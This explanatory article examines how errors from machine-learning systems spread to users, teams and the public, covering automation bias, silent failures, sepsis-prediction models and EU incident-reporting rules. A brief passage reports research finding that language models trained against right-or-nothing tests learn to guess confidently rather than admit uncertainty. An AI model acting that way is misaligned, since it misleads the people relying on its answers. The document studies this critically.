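# How machine-learning errors spread through users, teams and public trust

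## What a machine-learning malfunction is and how it reaches people

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use it to assess loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and office workers to draft letters and summarise documents. All such software makes mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends largely on what people do next. For example, someone might accept a wrong output, a colleague might build on it and put it in a file, and months later the organisation may have to answer for it in public.

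A malfunction, as the term is used here, is any output of a deployed system that is wrong for the user's purpose, even if the software is running exactly as designed. This is broader than the everyday sense, which suggests something broken, but computer engineers have long worked with much the same idea. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. By that definition, a system can fail by departing from its specification, or while meeting a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. Machine learning is especially prone to the second kind of failure. Nobody can write a complete specification of what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so developers supply examples instead, and a model can fit those examples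 well and still be wrong about the next patient.

A crash is easy to deal with because the program stops or shows an error message, so the user knows there is nothing to act on. A wrong output from a learned system usually appears in the same format and the same place on the screen as a right one. If nothing signals the failure, it is a silent error. Older automation could also fail without stopping. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

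### How learned systems produce outputs and err

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as spam and not spam. Developers give it labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its sorting matches the labels as closely as possible. This in effect draws a boundary between the categories, and a new case that falls on the wrong side gets the wrong label. Sometimes the boundary has the wrong shape. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to a circular region. In other cases, the labelled examples contain no pattern for any boundary to follow.

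A risk score is a number, often a probability, that estimates how likely a future event is, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient returning to hospital within a month. A model derives it from records of what happened to similar people. A single case can rarely prove a score wrong, because one in ten patients with a 10% score should fall ill. The score is wrong if 25% of the people who received it fall ill, or if the model ranks the wrong people as most at risk. Someone also has to choose the score at which staff should act, and can choose badly even when the scores are decent. Suppose a condition affects 10 people in 10,000, and an alarm catches all ten but also goes off for 5% of everyone else. Staff will see about 500 false alarms along with the 10 true ones.

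Text generators, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from an enormous amount of text which text is likely, and they produce an answer piece by piece. Likely text may be false. Invented content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked one leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

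Their paper shows mathematically why errors of this kind would arise even if the training text contained none. Any text generator can also classify statements as valid or invalid, according to whether it gives them more than a certain probability. The generator's error rate is at least about twice that classifier's. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier does badly, so the generator must too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to a model after its first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this second stage because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will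 outscore one that signals its uncertainty.

### The path of an error

In an invented case, an officer at a local council asks a text generator how long residents have to appeal against a parking fine. The output is 21 days, but the correct figure is 28. The officer, who is the first user, could stop the error by looking up the rule, but she pastes the figure into a briefing note. A colleague on her team uses the note to write a standard letter, which goes into the council's template library. The letter is now a record that people can find and use without knowing where the figure came from. A neighbouring council copies the template. Residents of both towns give up on appeals they could still have made. A newspaper reports the error, and some of its readers stop trusting letters from the council.

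An error can pass from a model's output to a first user, then through a team and into a record, and from there to other organisations and the public. Many errors stop early. Others skip stages, as when a chatbot on a company's website gives a wrong answer directly to a customer.

An error spreads when someone else acts on it or changes a belief because of it. Wrong text that sits unread in a log has not spread, however many backup copies exist. An error has spread to the newspaper reader who now doubts the council's letters because of it, even though she never received one.

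In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) examine teams that supervise several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. One agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can grow as it passes between agents and become hard to detect or trace to its source. They also argue that trouble can start well before any wrong output, when an organisation divides up the work. People whose role is vague, or who only click to approve, lose track of the situation and are less likely to catch a failure later. The paper synthesises earlier literature, and its model of how failures cascade still needs testing.

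### Counting the errors that get through

A simple sum gives a first estimate of how many errors survive:

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × share missed at the first check × share missed at the second check, and so on for any further checks

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A first check that catches 70% of these errors leaves 60. A second check that is equally good and independent of the first leaves 18. Independent means that the second check is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, all 60 get through.

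A better system does not guarantee fewer surviving errors. If the error rate halves to 1%, the checkers will see fewer mistakes and may relax until each catches only 40%. Of the 100 errors, 60 would then survive the first check and 36 would survive the second, twice as many as before.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is known and steady, that checkers can notice errors by looking at the output, and that they check the last output as carefully as the first, although 49 of every 50 are right. It leaves out correct outputs that checkers wrongly reject. It also counts each surviving error once, although a single wrong figure in a template may affect thousands of people. The later sections test each of these assumptions.

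### Earlier research on automation

Researchers studied how well people check machines long before machine learning reached offices. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic paper on the subject, and it covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. The operators are then mostly left to watch that the automatic system works and take over when it doesn't.

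Automation makes it harder both to monitor a plant and to take over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without practice, so the person who takes over is rusty just when the plant is behaving strangely. Experiments had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

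Another difficulty would remain even with more training. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator can, but the operator must then judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. In the same paper, Bainbridge describes how a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but most wrong outputs from learned systems are not obvious.

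In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that researchers still use. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which in practice means acting on wrong outputs that a reasonable check would have caught. Disuse is the neglect of automation. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the condition was. The 500 false alarms in the example above would lead most people to ignore the alarm, including the ten times it was correct. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers or managers without due regard for how the people around it will then perform.

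Trust and reliance are separate, so misuse cannot be put down to too much trust alone. Reliance is acting on a system's output. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system and still leave it off because there is no time to turn it on.

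People who rely on a faulty aid make two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an omission error as missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or in spite of that information. Skitka measured both with 80 students who performed a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events that called for a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

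On another six events, the aid recommended the wrong action while the instruments showed the right one. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet they followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six events. They also underestimated the accuracy of its instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They relied on the aid more than their own opinion of it would justify, which shows why it helps to distinguish attitude from behaviour.

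The students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for the others. Removing the aid would have prevented one type of mistake but caused more of another. The participants were undergraduates and Skitka planted the faults, so the percentages will not apply to a cockpit or an office, but the gap on the six unprompted events is hard to dismiss.

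### What learned systems change

Engineers write the rules of a conventional control system, and a well-trained operator can learn what the process ought to be doing. Nobody writes the rules of a learned model, so its failures are hard to predict. In the spring of 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several well-known language models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. One model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Few users would expect software that can write a competent essay to fail at this, and such unexpected failures leave anyone checking its output with little idea of where to look. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, revisited Bainbridge's warnings forty years later in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She judged them still pertinent and added five more, including that AI is difficult to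 understand and that its limits are opaque.

Learned systems, unlike pressure gauges, also produce fluent language. Readers often take bad spelling or a vague answer as a sign of careless work. Language models rarely misspell, and when they lack the information to answer, they still tend to give specifics, such as an exact date instead of "sometime in autumn". Ahmed and colleagues call this effect an illusion of correctness, which leads teams to accept flawed conclusions too early.

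The users have also changed. Bainbridge's operators were employees who had some training for the plant and could call a supervisor, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot about almost any subject. *Ironies of Generative AI*, a review that draws on the older automation research, reports that generative tools raise productivity in some studies, but that in many others people use them ineffectively and lose productivity. Part of the difficulty is checking the answers. The council officer asked about the appeal deadline because she did not know it, so she could not have recognized "21 days" as wrong.

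## Why many machine-learning errors go unnoticed

People like the council officer miss machine-learning errors, and so do experts and the organisations that run the systems. This is partly because of how models produce their outputs. It is also partly because of things outside the model, since the correct answer may come late, never come, or change because somebody acted on the prediction.

### An answer for every input

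Most classifiers cannot leave an input unclassified. Suppose the same council uses one to sort incoming letters into parking, housing and council tax, and a resident writes in about a dangerous dog. None of the categories fits, but the classifier has to pick one, so it files the letter under parking. Nothing distinguishes it from the other letters there until somebody reads it.

The classifier may also report high confidence. A typical classifier gives each category a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the dog letter scores −5 for parking and −8 for each of the other two categories, all poor scores. Because e⁻⁵ is about 20 times e⁻⁸, parking gets 20/22, or 91%, which means only that it fits better than the other two. If the council had a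 person read every letter with a confidence below 80%, that would catch some doubtful cases but not this one.

A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether it is right, even on familiar material. A model is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Such a model is still wrong in about one in twenty of the cases to which it gives 95% confidence, and its confidence doesn't show which ones. Language models' confidence is even harder to interpret because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), these models cannot reliably express uncertainty.

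### Slow decline and missing answers

A model can become less accurate when the data it receives differs from the data developers used to train it. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can arise when a laboratory buys a new analyser or a town's population gets older. The software keeps running and its outputs look the same as before. Suppose an office gets 50 outputs a week and the error rate rises gradually from 2% to 4% over a year. Wrong outputs would increase from an average of one a week to two, and few people would notice the difference, especially if they had begun to check less.

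Some measures of accuracy can also hide a shift. Risk scores are often judged by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score doubles, even though a patient with a true risk of 10% now gets a score of 20%.

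*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for delirium, acute kidney injury and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) at two German hospitals. The researchers trained the models on records from earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the three conditions, but the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted. By the researchers' calculations, the models remained just as useful for deciding whom to treat, so a shift does not always do damage. However, the researchers were testing models they had built themselves.

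The same paper mentions a hospital elsewhere that shut down its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled. Staff could hardly overlook that increase, but they might not have noticed a problem if the alerts had halved, because the wards would only have become quieter.

Other software can also cause a shift, because people who act on one model's predictions change the data that another model receives. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. In it, researchers simultaneously introduced one model to predict kidney injury and another to predict death, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

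To notice an error, somebody needs a correct answer to compare the output with. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower with a low risk score repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The residents who gave up on their parking appeals did not complain, because they believed the letter.

In medicine, the "correct answer" in the data often depends on what doctors did. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a standard definition of sepsis that requires signs of a suspected infection. A patient met this requirement only if staff had ordered a body-fluid culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed a patient's sepsis, the data would record that patient as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to raise an alert would count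 as correct.

### Missed alerts and the Erlanger case

When a system raises a false alarm, somebody investigates and finds nothing wrong. A missed problem raises no alarm to investigate, so people have to discover the error some other way.

At Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, a nurse's slurred speech led to the discovery of errors by Sentri7, AI-powered software for detecting missing drugs. Such software compares records from medication cabinets with patients' health records. According to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, in March 2025 the nurse began taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around 30 June, colleagues saw him swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test, the hospital fired him, and he later admitted the thefts. The hospital then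 audited four months of his records and found about five instances in which Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, as well as further mismatches that "should have been flagged", according to the state nursing board's order.

Nobody has publicly explained why this happened. According to the board's order, the software was in an "initial learning phase". An executive at Wolters Kluwer, the company behind Sentri7, said without discussing Erlanger that there is no such phase, because the software trains on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. Terri Vidals, the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error, since catching thefts like these is about the most basic thing the software does. Jacob Smith, who heads drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, suggested that such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. A Wolters Kluwer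 spokesperson declined to answer questions about the case but said the company remained "confident in our software". Even if Vidals is right, the error was silent, because the staff had no sign that thefts were going undetected.

The software had done well in a peer-reviewed 2022 study, according to CBS News. Researchers ran it on two years of data from ten hospitals to look for 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It found all of them, between a week and 18 months sooner than people had. The study's main author worked for the company that then owned the software. A more basic limit is that the test could include only thieves whom people had caught, so it could not measure how often the software misses thefts that people also miss.

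### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence needed to check it. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because a model predicts a heart attack. If no heart attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked.

A harmful use of a model can make the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and patients with slow-growing tumours do tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the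 treatment from the patients it was helping and keeps giving it to the others.

In an invented example, the hospital at first gives everyone radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months, and of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 do. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but when the hospital stops giving it to the second, 20 more patients die within six months, leaving 20 survivors in that group. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because tumour growth now predicts survival better. Anyone who monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

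A calibration check would detect the change here, since the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and the actual rate was 20%. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either no patient's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment made no difference.

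A model's accuracy can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high risk score, fewer of those people fall ill, and the scores separate the sick from the healthy less well. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC, which measures this separation, might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the proofs cover a simple situation with one yes-or-no characteristic, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In numerical experiments, the researchers found harmful models with good accuracy without assuming extreme treatment effects, but nobody knows how common such models are in practice. The researchers prefer to test a model in a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, but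 a small hospital could rarely afford one. The usual alternative, monitoring the model's performance after launch, has the same problem because clinicians who act to prevent a predicted outcome alter the data later used to evaluate the model, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) describe in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

### How many cases an audit needs

Even where correct answers are available, errors can go unnoticed if people check too few outputs. If a system has an error rate of p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one error requires about 300 checks if the error rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A manager who checks 30 outputs from a system with a 1% error rate has only a 26% chance of finding an error. If 300 checks turn up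 no errors, one can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

Detecting a change is harder. Suppose the error rate used to be 2% and an auditor wants to know whether it has risen to 4%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of cases:

n = (1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 480

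The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes the old rate is known to be exactly 2%. If the auditor has to estimate that rate from a sample too, the number of cases needed rises to about 1,140 from before the change and the same number from after it.

If someone in the office with 50 outputs a week has time to check ten of them properly, checking 480 cases would take 48 weeks. By then the system would have produced 2,400 outputs, with about 96 errors instead of 48. These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. If she catches only 70% of them, even finding a single error when the error rate is 1% takes about 430 cases instead of 300.

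A small hospital has even less data for measuring what a system misses, because only patients who have the condition count. A hospital that admits 5,000 people a year, 2% of whom have sepsis, will see 100 sepsis cases. If the model misses a third of them, the hospital could use a full year of data to estimate that share only to within about nine percentage points either way. To find the missed cases, someone would also have to review the records of patients who never triggered an alert.

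Staff can check a system with less work by feeding it made-up cases with known answers, such as a test record with a missing vial of fentanyl. This shows whether a basic function works at all, but not how often the system is wrong about real cases. Organisations that use the same product could also pool their results. Ten small hospitals doing this would reach 480 cases ten times as fast as one alone.

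### The Epic sepsis model

An independent check of a machine-learning model can take years. Epic, a company whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score, and a high score triggers an alert. Three years after the release, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported.

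According to a summary from the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred, and sent alerts for 18% of all patients. By these figures, roughly one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. A doctor on the ward would have seen about seven false alarms for every true one and might well have complained about them, but she had no list of the patients the model missed. To get one, the researchers had to go back through ten months of records and apply their own definition of sepsis.

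Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other evaluations of the model's first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

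In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. The 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first version at every site. False alarms remained common, however. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

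The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that used the higher threshold when it needed the lower one would get fewer alerts and miss more patients, and no error message would appear. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a patient's stay if there is no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, this left the model with no reliable score before sepsis began in 30% of cases.

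The improvement is probably real, but the figures may slightly overstate the new model's performance, because alerts could have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. However, the hospitals recorded sepsis about as often as before the change. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died. They also report that, by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the critical evaluation appeared.

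### Who would learn of an error

Many of the people who run machine-learning systems don't look for errors, even though they are the obvious people to find them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes most clinical AI tools now in use as never systematically re-evaluated, with monitoring rarely funded and even more rarely required. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after launch.

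Whether a monitoring plan catches errors also depends on what it checks. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with a quarterly review, and a full re-evaluation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. Such a plan would catch many kinds of decline, but its AUROC trigger would not catch the harmful radiotherapy model, because that model's AUROC rose.

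An organisation that finds an error often has no duty to tell anyone. US hospitals must report stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but the reports need not mention any AI software involved. Hospitals also do not have to disclose that they use drug-monitoring programs or report when these fail. CBS News learned of the Erlanger case from a routine release of disciplinary orders against nurses. Three specialists in preventing drug theft said they had never seen a public record of such a failure before, although more than 1,500 hospitals use the leading rival product alone, according to the vendors' figures.

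*Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can be indirect, as when a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Organisations that use the system must tell the supplier what they know. The supplier normally has up to 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement.

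The reporting period begins when the supplier becomes aware of the incident, so it never begins for an error that nobody notices. An ordinary wrong output also doesn't count as a serious incident, which probably excludes the council's letter, even though it did a little harm to each of many residents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the EU's draft guidelines on Article 73 can miss harm that builds up over many events or arises between several systems, because they assume that one system causes one harmful event.

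Most suppliers do not yet have to comply, because in July the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products already under EU rules, such as medical devices. When negotiators reached the provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems. Systems already in service before the new dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, so an old tool could stay outside them for years. Most member states were not ready for the original date anyway. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that only nine of the 27 had fully designated their national authorities by June 2026.

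Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is already reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

Without mandatory reports, researchers turn to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an incident to it, usually with news articles as evidence, and editors review the submissions. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of workplace cases so far, used all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025. A language model, GPT-5, classified 286 of them, about 23%, as having happened at work.

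To test this method, two researchers labelled 100 incidents themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Their agreement with each other was 0.79. GPT-5 at first scored 0.66 against their agreed labels, and 0.85 after they rewrote its instructions. But they tested the new instructions on the same 100 incidents they had used to revise them, so the model may do somewhat worse on the rest.

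The team then analysed 214 of the workplace incidents and attributed 179 of them to a mismatch between how the system behaved and what workers wanted, most often a basic answer where workers wanted a precise one. This result is less certain than the count. The team inferred what workers wanted from a survey of other people who knew the same kinds of task, and used GPT-5 to judge from news reports whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot establish causes as an experiment would. They also warn that the database mostly holds newsworthy, US-focused harms. For example, overly polite systems caused almost none of the incidents, but news outlets rarely report on a chatbot agreeing with a worker's bad idea.

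The same limit applies to trends. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 incidents from the database and found that reported cases of overreliance had increased as AI came into wider use. Some of that rise may come from journalists paying more attention, and a database built on news omits errors that nobody noticed. In ten months at Michigan, the first Epic model failed to flag 1,709 patients with sepsis, though doctors may have recognised many of them without an alert. That one hospital's total is higher than the number of incidents of all kinds worldwide in the database in November 2025.

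## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

The council officer could have found her mistake in two minutes by opening the parking rules. People skip many such checks, often because the system has nearly always been right. Psychologists have studied this habit since the early days of cockpit automation, and they disagree about how often it is a mistake.

### Complacency and automation bias

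Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Suppose software gives an officer a figure of 21 days, but the correct figure in the rules is 28. If she never opens the rules, she may be complacent. If she reads them and still writes 21 because the software's answer sounded certain, she shows automation bias. A reminder to check the rules might help in the first case but would not in the second.

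Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Other researchers had treated automation bias as a flaw in decision-making, in which people accept the machine's answer instead of weighing the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that this happens, but point out that people have to take in the evidence before they can weigh it against the advice. Someone who relies on an aid may look straight at the evidence without registering it.

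Their model describes a loop. The system's reliability, the person's other work and her attitude to automation all affect how much attention she gives to checking. If she gives a little less attention and nothing goes wrong, which is the usual result with a reliable system, she learns that less was enough and may give even less the next time. A failure would break the loop only if she noticed it, and by then she is less likely to notice.

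Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

### The flight simulator experiments

The first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report from the same laboratory, describes more fully an experiment with the same design and 24 participants.

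Each participant in the 1992 experiment did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted out of place, the software normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes the software missed a fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

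Each participant completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 faults in each block. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 faults in every block for half of this group and nine for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next.

In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the software had missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last two blocks, the researchers turned off the software's fault detection. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group, although both had done about equally well when they watched the gauges by hand at the start.

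The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and keep that view if the device goes on behaving the same way. When software's reliability keeps changing, people have no chance to settle on a view.

More frequent failures did not seem to keep people alert. Participants whose software missed seven faults in every block did not do significantly better than those whose software missed two. These subgroups were so small that a real difference could have gone undetected, but the result is some evidence against the idea that people watch an unreliable system more closely than a reliable one.

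In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Participants missed faults when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks. Most people who use machine learning at work also have other tasks.

Even the better software in these experiments missed one fault in eight, more than most people would tolerate in an office. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance when automation is at least 99% reliable, but the experiment did not test that.

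### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so nobody should check everything. A simple rule gives the point at which a check is worth making:

probability of an error × loss if it gets through × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes £2 worth of the council officer's time and catches 70% of errors, and each wrong letter does £200 of damage. If 2% of the software's answers are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × £200 × 0.7 = £2.80, so it is worth £2. If 1% are wrong, it prevents a loss of only £1.40 and she would do better to skip it. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.4%. Over 1,000 answers, the sums look like this:

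| Error rate | Errors | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 35 | £7,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 |
| 2% | 20 | 14 | £2,800 | £2,000 | £800 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | £1,400 | £2,000 | −£600 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.7 | £140 | £2,000 | −£1,860 |

An officer who stops checking as the software improves may therefore be making a sensible decision, but that depends heavily on how much each error costs. If each error did £20,000 of damage, checking would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.1%, because the same £2,000 of checking would prevent an average loss of £14,000.

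The officer's chance of catching an error can also change. If errors become so rare that she starts to skim and catches only 40% of them, the break-even error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.5%. At an error rate of 2%, checking is then no longer worth her time unless she goes back to doing it properly.

The rule also depends on her knowing the error rate, which she learns mainly by checking. Suppose she stops when the rate is 1% and it later rises to 4%. Each check she skips now costs the council an average of £3.60, but she has no way of finding out. The rule therefore undervalues an occasional check, which can also show her when to start checking regularly again.

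The calculation changes again when someone else bears the loss. In this example, most of the £200 loss falls on residents who miss their chance to appeal. Suppose the officer herself risks only £20 worth of embarrassment and extra work. At an error rate of 2%, a check that costs her £2 of effort saves her an average of 28p. Checking is worthwhile for her only if more than about 14% of answers are wrong. At any error rate between 1.4% and 14%, the check is worth making for everyone taken together but not for her. She could therefore let too many errors through even if she reasoned perfectly and had no bias towards machines. Conversely, an officer who would lose her job over a single mistake, and whose employer pays for her time, may check far more than is worthwhile.

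When a checker misses an error, other people can suffer far more than the checker does, as a fatal crash in 2018 shows. A test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for ineffective oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency. The operator herself was at little risk in a collision with a pedestrian, and on most trips a glance at a phone would have had no consequences.

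### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that many studies of complacency had not shown that anyone checked too little. A person with several tasks has to look away from each one some of the time. If an instrument rarely needs attention, the best strategy may be to look at it rarely, and someone who follows that strategy perfectly will still miss some faults.

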